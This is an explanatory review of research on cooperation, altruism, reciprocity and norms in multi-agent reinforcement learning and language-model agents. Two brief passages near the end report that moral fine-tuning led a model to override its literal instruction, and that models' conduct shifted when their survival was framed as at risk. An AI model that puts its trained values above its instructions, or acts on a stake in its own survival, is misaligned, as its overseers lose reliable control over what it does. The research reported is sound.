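To test whether the method could adapt to new partners, Song and colleagues placed one learner among nine scripted agents that defected unless their partner's score was above 0.5. All scores started at zero, so the scripted agents would all have defected without the learner. Each act of cooperation raised the score a scripted agent gave its partner by 0.25. The learner therefore had to cooperate with an agent three times before that agent would cooperate in return, or fewer if gossip helped, and it learned to do so. When the learner was at a hub of the network, the high scores it gave these agents spread to their neighbours, and the scripted agents began to cooperate with one another as well.

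In a mixed population, the learner cooperated slightly less with two unconditional cooperators than with partners whose cooperation depended on its reputation. Only the risk of harming its reputation with those other partners seems to have kept it from exploiting the unconditional cooperators more.

When all ten agents were learners, they cooperated most in scale-free networks and least when every agent was connected to every other, which fits Son and colleagues' findings. Cooperation dropped markedly without gossip and never emerged without direct experience. In a ten-agent version of Coins, the improvement over other methods was only moderate. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents may need more information about past behaviour in that game.

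In the fully connected network, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had just defected against. In the scale-free network, agents at the edges sometimes defected after mutual cooperation and otherwise always cooperated. Neither rule looks much like stern judging. The second rule works among agents with similar habits, but a newcomer that always defected would never take part in mutual cooperation, so the edge agents would apparently keep cooperating with it unless gossip changed their behavior.

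## Concern for others or strategic exchange

An agent that cleans the river to protect its reputation can behave exactly like one that cleans because other agents' apples add to its own reward. Their behavior differs only when circumstances change, for instance when no one tracks reputations anymore. Researchers call both agents altruistic, prosocial or reciprocal, but these words don't separate three questions: whether another agent's welfare enters the agent's objective, whether the agent still helps when no one can repay it, and whether it follows a standard that its group shares and enforces, even when it is only a bystander.

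### Motives, repayment and norms

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated animal, even at an immediate loss to the helper, if the recipient is likely to return the help later. This explains how helping benefits the helper, but not the helper's motive. Trivers also suggested that human gratitude, sympathy and guilt evolved partly because they keep such exchanges going. Someone may therefore help out of real sympathy, even though sympathy evolved partly because help was usually returned.

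The psychologist Daniel Batson called help altruistic only if the helper's ultimate goal is the other's welfare, rather than something like relief from the helper's own distress. In experiments from the early 1980s, Batson and colleagues had volunteers watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Most of those who felt little empathy left if they could, but most of those who felt more took her place even when leaving was easy.

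The objective a learning agent trains on is the nearest thing it has to an ultimate goal. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an agent's altruism by a number from −1 to 1. At 0 the agent ignores others' welfare, at 1 it values their welfare as much as its own, and negative values mean it wants to harm them. The method assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, which is not true of a reciprocator. Tit-for-tat would look generous if observed only among cooperators, and selfish or spiteful if observed only among defectors.

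The label "altruism" can also cover quite weak concern for others. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes one version as particularly common, in which an agent's reward is a mixture of its own reward and the group's average. If there are five agents, the two parts have equal weight and each apple gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, then an agent's mixed reward is 0.6 when it eats an apple and 0.1 when another agent does.

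Some people repay a kindness even when they have nothing more to gain from it. *A Theory of Reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) models people who reward kind acts and punish unkind ones, judging kindness by intention as well as outcome. A low offer seems less unkind to them if the proposer could not have made a better one. Such people would return a favour to someone they will never meet again, but they might not help a stranger who has done nothing for them.

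Norms need not involve concern for anyone. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm on condition that others who matter to them follow it or approve of it. Moral norms, by contrast, are often considered unconditional. Someone who would drop a rule if the neighbours did can still follow it sincerely, and can object when one stranger breaks it at another's expense.

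### Apples behind a wall

The most direct evidence on help without repayment comes from three small games that Hughes and colleagues built for their inequity-averse agents. The games are modeled on the dictator game from economics, in which one person decides how to divide a sum with an anonymous stranger. Most people give away between 10% and 50%, although a selfish person would give nothing. In the agents' versions, two players are in separate rooms, and one of them has a button that affects the other. An episode ends when the players have collected all the apples.

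| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | Moves the left player's uneaten apples to the right room | Guilty agents |
| Give apples | Twice as many in the left room | Adds apples to the right room, at no cost to the left player | Guilty agents |
| Take apples | Twice as many in the left room | Lets the right player remove the left player's uneaten apples | Envious agents |

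Selfish agents had no reason to press the button in any of the games, and they behaved accordingly. Guilty agents gave apples away even in Dictate apples, where this could only reduce what they ate. Envious agents destroyed the richer player's apples although they gained none themselves.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how strong each preference has to be. Suppose that Dictate apples starts with 10 apples, and that the left player eats $k$ of them, at least half, before sending the rest across. Its utility is then

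$$k - \beta\,(2k - 10)$$

Each further apple is worth 1 but widens the lead by 2, so the player stops at 5 if its guilt weight $\beta$ is above one half. In Give apples, any guilt is enough to make the player give, because giving doesn't reduce its own reward. In Take apples, suppose the right player has 5 apples and the left player 10. The right player's utility is $5-5\alpha$ if it leaves the button alone and 5 if it presses it at once, so any envy is enough to make it press. A player with both guilt and envy does better to wait until the other has eaten 5 apples and then destroy the rest, which leaves them equal.

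The wall rules out repayment, so the guilty agents helped without any prospect of return. But the other player's welfare enters their objective only through the gap between the two players. A guilty agent that is ahead could also narrow the gap by leaving apples uneaten, but it prefers giving them away because each apple given closes the gap by two, while each apple left uneaten closes it by one. Once the players are level, it has no further interest in how the other fares. This indifference is clearer in Take apples, where pressing the button makes nobody better off.

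The games also include nothing like the exit in Batson's experiments. The program calculates the penalty from everyone's actual rewards, so an agent cannot avoid it by looking away. Switching off the comparison would increase an agent's reward, so an agent that could do it would presumably learn to, and Batson would count that as relieving one's own distress.

### What each system wants

The other systems differ just as much, and knowing the answer to one of the three questions for a given agent is little help in predicting the other two.

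| Agent | Does another's welfare enter its objective? | Does it help without repayment? | Does it uphold a shared standard as a bystander? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Yes, in its cooperative policy | Yes, unless the co-player defects | No |
| Guilty agents | Only while the other is behind | Yes, when ahead | No |
| Envious agents | Negatively, while the other is ahead | No | No, they fine whoever is ahead |
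| Benevolent agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imitators | No, only a match in conduct | No | No |
| Reciprocators | Yes, positively or negatively | Only to return a favour | No |
| Influence agents | No | Only by accident | No |
| LOLA and Advantage Alignment | Only as a means | No | No |
| Agents with reputations | No | No | Only when it pays |

The tit-for-tat agent is more generous than its name suggests, since it punishes only departures from cooperation that benefit its partner. If its partner in Coins broke down and stopped moving, the agent would keep leaving the partner's coins alone. If an innovator in Cleanup broke down in the same way, Eccles and colleagues' imitators would have a reason to stop cleaning, because they lose reward for being nicer than the innovator.

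If agents know which step is the last, only those that value reciprocity for its own sake still have a reason to return a favour then. Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator has one because it earns intrinsic reward for returning the favour, as people do in Falk and Fischbacher's model. A LOLA agent returns cooperation only to affect what its co-player learns, so it has no reason to do so at the last step. The same is true of the agents whose cooperation grew out of mutual extortion, and of the innovators that went back to free-riding once their imitators were gone. These agents all take part in the kind of exchange that Trivers described, but without the sympathy. Influence agents do not even need an exchange, since they earn intrinsic reward for influencing others whether they help or harm them.

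### A designer's term or a motive

Every agent in the table with some concern for others has it because researchers added a term to its reward. A sceptic could say that such an agent cares about nobody and only does what its designers built it to do.

If the complaint is about where the term came from, it applies to people too, because their capacity for sympathy comes from natural selection and upbringing rather than choice. Hughes and colleagues left open whether a dislike of inequity could evolve among learning agents. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried to evolve social motives without fixing their form in advance. A small neural network with two hidden units computed each agent's intrinsic reward from the reward traces of all five players. Agents learned in the usual way from the game's reward plus this intrinsic reward.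 Over a longer period, the program copied the more successful reward networks and made small random changes to their weights.

When each agent had its own reward network, whose success depended on that agent's return, mostly selfish motives evolved. With randomly chosen partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without social motives, which earned nothing, and only moderately better in Harvest. Agents did cooperate when the researchers grouped cooperative agents with each other, for instance by how much each had cleaned in the last episode. Grouping worked only if the agents also had reward networks. Agents also cooperated with random partners when all five players in a game shared one reward network, whose success depended on the group's total return. These agents did about as well as agents with Hughes and colleagues' hand-tuned inequity aversion.

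The shared motives also differed between the games. In Cleanup, one hidden unit became almost irrelevant, and the agents simply found other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units had large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues think this more complex motive may have kept others from taking too many apples.

Evolved motives still depend on the designer, because Wang and colleagues decided that the group's return would determine which motives survived. They compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads when the groups that hold it do well. People may be similar, since their social motives also developed under conditions they did not choose. The outside origin of a motive is therefore a poor reason to deny that an agent has it.

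It is hard to tell what the agent has learned. The intrinsic reward operates during training, and the finished policy only turns observations into actions. A policy whose training reward depended on other agents' apples may have learned to produce apples for them, or it may have learned to walk to the river whenever the water is dirty. The two would behave differently only in situations that training did not cover, such as one where the river's pollution no longer affected the apples.

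*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes testing whether an agent helps for moral reasons by checking whether it is less sensitive to a rising cost of helping than to a rising cost of something morally neutral. The researchers measured how trained agents responded as the cost of helping rose, but did not run the neutral comparison. An agent that keeps helping however high the cost may just be inflexible, so they draw no conclusion yet about its moral cognition.

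The test also suits some motives better than others. An agent that values another's reward half as much as its own should stop helping when the cost exceeds half the benefit, even though its limited concern for the other is part of its objective. Indifference to cost would be better evidence that an agent follows a rule.

### Learning a norm from punishment

Unlike the agents in the table, those in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) are designed to enforce a rule because their group has it. They cannot see each other's rewards or policies, only a public record of who punished whom, who could have punished but did not, and what the potential punisher had in view. The researchers compare this to traffic, where drivers cannot broadcast their rewards but can honk.

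From the record, each agent trains a classifier $\Psi(o)$, which estimates the probability that the group would punish what the agent sees in observation $o$. If it then punishes someone, it receives an intrinsic reward of

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +a & \text{if } \Psi(o) \geq 0.5 \\ -b & \text{if } \Psi(o) < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

An agent that does not punish gets no reward or penalty, whether or not the group's practice is to punish. In the main experiments, the penalty $b$ for punishing against the group's practice was twice the reward $a$ for punishing in line with it. The agent does not have to be the victim to receive the reward, and the formula does not account for whether the offence hurt anyone.

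Vinitsky and colleagues used a version of the berry-farming game from the later Melting Pot contest, with berries in three colours. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so free-riders are easy to spot. The first hit from a punishing beam freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps.

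Over 20 training runs, the dominant colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more than ordinary learners even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They did not punish more often overall, so the gain must have come from their choice of whom to punish. Collective returns also rose in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if the agents concentrate on removing one kind.

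In some runs the group settled on a norm of planting blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn this pattern and the intrinsic reward strengthens it. This outcome fits Bicchieri's account, in which people can keep up a norm that few like because each expects the others to follow it.

The agents also fall short of that account because they receive intrinsic reward for enforcing the norm but none for obeying it. They obey to avoid punishment, so an agent that nobody could punish would have no reason to plant. Their enforcement is also less conditional than it looks. The researchers stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, so if the group's practice later changed, each agent would still be rewarded for enforcing the old norm. When the classifiers kept learning, returns rose early and then fell.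 Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have stopped recognising an offence once it had almost disappeared. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with the full public record.

Whether this is enough for a norm depends on the standard one applies to people. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that much human enforcement is probably very simple. Unfamiliar behaviour makes people uncomfortable, which makes them less friendly. People also adapt how they punish after watching others punish (*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*). *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* raises the opposite worry, that the standard could be set too low. Female fruit flies come to prefer males that look like those they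 saw other females choose. The flies conform to a local tradition, but it would be odd to say that they follow a norm. Unlike the flies, Vinitsky and colleagues' agents enforce the pattern on others, but they cannot say that an act was wrong or give a reason.

Selfish agents can learn to punish on behalf of others too, if it makes them more attractive partners. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* compares punishment by victims with punishment by third parties. When agents chose their partners, those that punished defectors became popular, which encouraged more punishment. With third-party punishment, agents learned more slowly and made more mistakes while learning. Punishment by a third party is therefore weak evidence that it cares about others, or even about a norm, unless it gains nothing by punishing.

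### The use of a pointless rule

Agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' game could settle on an inferior norm, but a norm with no purpose of its own can also help a group. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put agents in a foraging game where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry more successfully when it was taboo and other agents punished anyone who ate it. The punishment warned them early, much as inequity penalties did for Hughes and colleagues' agents.

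The researchers then also made a harmless berry taboo. This rule removes a source of food and protects nobody, but with it agents learned faster and more stably to punish violations and comply with the taboos, and groups did better in the middle stages of learning. A later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, reports higher overall returns. The extra rule gives agents more practice. If one in ten of the berries that untrained agents ate were poisonous, and three in ten were harmless but taboo, agents would see four times as many violations with both rules as with the useful rule alone.

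An earlier theoretical paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), proves that if pointless rules have no downside, groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs. The condition matters because a taboo on good food does have a downside. In the 2020 experiment, the benefit was clearest while agents were still learning, which is when practice is most useful. Köster and colleagues chose the taboos, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to learn what the group disapproved of.

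### Rewards for acting morally

Designers can also build moral principles directly into the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several such principles in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 2. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1. Each pair of Q-learners played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs.

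| Agent | What it is rewarded for | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | To defect against everyone |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | To cooperate with everyone |
| Deontological | Loses 5 if it defects after the co-player cooperated | To cooperate with everyone |
| Kind | Gains 5 whenever it cooperates | To cooperate with everyone |
| Equality-seeking | Equal payoffs | To match its co-player, slowly and unreliably |

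The utilitarian, deontological and kind agents cooperated fully with one another, and selfish agents exploited them in every run. Only the utilitarian agent's reward includes anyone else's payoff. The kind agent is rewarded for the act of cooperating, whatever its effects. The two would behave differently if a lone defector got 7 instead of 4. The players would then earn a total of 8 when one defected and 6 when both cooperated, so a utilitarian agent would defect against a cooperator, while a kind agent would still cooperate.

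The deontological reward forbids betraying a cooperator but doesn't require retaliation, so it captures only half of tit-for-tat. After the co-player has defected, both actions earn this agent zero, now and later, so its steady cooperation with defectors may only reflect how the program broke ties. The equality-seeking agent gets its full reward from either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. It was the only moral agent that selfish players could not exploit, but two equality-seeking agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs. With longer training, these agents slowly became cooperative.

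In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), the same researchers let agents in populations of 16 choose their partners. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type, including new antisocial types, such as an agent rewarded for minimising the total payoff. Cooperation reached about 70% when the largest group was utilitarian or kind, and 60% when it was deontological.

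The deontological agents often chose aggressive partners, which then exploited them. Their reward may explain this choice. All the agents made a random move 5% of the time, so a deontological agent defected by accident in about 2.5% of its games. These accidents lowered its reward by an average of 0.125 per game with partners that had just cooperated, but didn't lower it with partners that had just defected, so it could obey its rule most safely by choosing partners that defected.

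Being surrounded by prosocial agents did little to make selfish agents cooperate. In the mainly utilitarian population, the selfish agent's cooperation fell to about 10%, since agents that cooperate with everybody give a selfish learner no reason to change. It stayed near 40% when most agents sought equality, although those agents cooperated only about 40% of the time themselves.

The approach also works on language models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small Gemma 2 model with the utilitarian and deontological rewards, using neutral labels for the moves. The model learned the moral strategies, could unlearn a selfish one, and applied some of what it had learned to other simple games. The researchers had prompted it for the action that would achieve the highest possible score, so the moral training evidently overrode the literal instruction.

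*MoralReason* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to written moral dilemmas. On dilemmas unlike those in training, a model's score for deontological reasoning rose by 0.450 to 0.657, while its scores for the other frameworks fell. Training towards virtue ethics worked less well. Neither result shows that a model would keep to its principles under pressure. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in social dilemmas with moral stakes, such as protecting privacy, and found that their conduct varied with the game, the moral framing and whether their survival was at risk. Every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, perhaps partly because the public goods game allowed partial contributions.

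### Tit-for-tat and the golden rule

An agent playing tit-for-tat treats others as they have treated it, while an agent following the golden rule treats others as it would want to be treated in their place. The two rules lead to the same behavior among cooperators but differ after a defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, the agent's cooperation gives a cooperating co-player 3 instead of 0 and a defecting one 5 instead of 1. Anyone would want the larger amount, so following the golden rule seems to mean cooperating every time. Kant raised a similar objection, that a criminal could use the rule to argue against the judge.

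Axelrod pointed out that unconditional cooperation hurts the person who practises it and, by rewarding exploiters, the strangers those exploiters meet next. A defender of the golden rule can reply that the agent should also put itself in the place of those strangers, where it would want someone to have punished the exploiter. The rule then supports only as much retaliation as is needed to protect people, which may be less than tit-for-tat would inflict.

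Another principle is to judge an action by what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Economists build it into *homo moralis*, a model of a person who gives weight $\kappa$ to the payoff they would get if others copied them, and the remaining weight to their actual payoff. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth $5-4\kappa$, so the person cooperates if $\kappa$ is above one half. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $3\kappa$ and defecting is worth 1, so the person cooperates if $\kappa$ is above one third. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on choices calculated from this kind of model, and another on purely self-interested choices.

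Some learning agents combine the golden rule with tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues' niceness network scores an imitator's actions as if the imitator were the one affected by them, but the imitator uses the score only to match the innovator's conduct. Morri and colleagues' agents value a co-player's position as if they were in it, but still punish defection. Mohamed and colleagues' self-referenced preferences are closer to the golden rule alone because they include no record of who has behaved well.

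George Bernard Shaw made the classic objection to the golden rule in 1903, when he warned against doing to others as you would have them do to you because "their tastes may not be the same." The objection applies to all these agents, because they judge others' experience by their own rewards. In Mohamed and colleagues' test, apples were worth more to some agents than to others, but all the agents liked apples. The berry-farming game would be a harder test. An agent that prefers red berries might use its own rewards to judge whether to replant a green field with red. It would estimate that the change would raise the reward of an agent that prefers green from 1 to 2 per berry, when it would actually lower it from 2 to 1. Giving more weight to the other agent's welfare would therefore make it more inclined to replant the field and leave that agent worse off.

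The usual reply to Shaw is that people should imagine having the other's tastes as well as being in the other's place. An agent then has to find out what those tastes are. It could observe the other's rewards, which self-referenced agents are designed to avoid, or infer the tastes from behaviour. Inference is hard because an agent that leaves red berries for others may be generous or may just not like red berries much. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* tries to estimate altruism and tastes together, but it assumes that the agents already know one another's rewards.

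Tit-for-tat largely avoids this problem, because a reciprocator can respond to what it has received without knowing what its partner enjoys. But the reciprocator still has to choose what to give back, and a favour the partner doesn't value gives the partner no reason to continue cooperating.

An agent can also help another without knowing its goals. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), a helper learns to increase the number of choices open to the other agent. In three environments, this helped the other agent about as much as training the helper with direct supervision, and sometimes more. The method suits a helper with one agent to help. In the berry-farming game, giving more choice to agents that prefer green berries would mean leaving them more of the field, which would slow the growth of red berries for everyone else.
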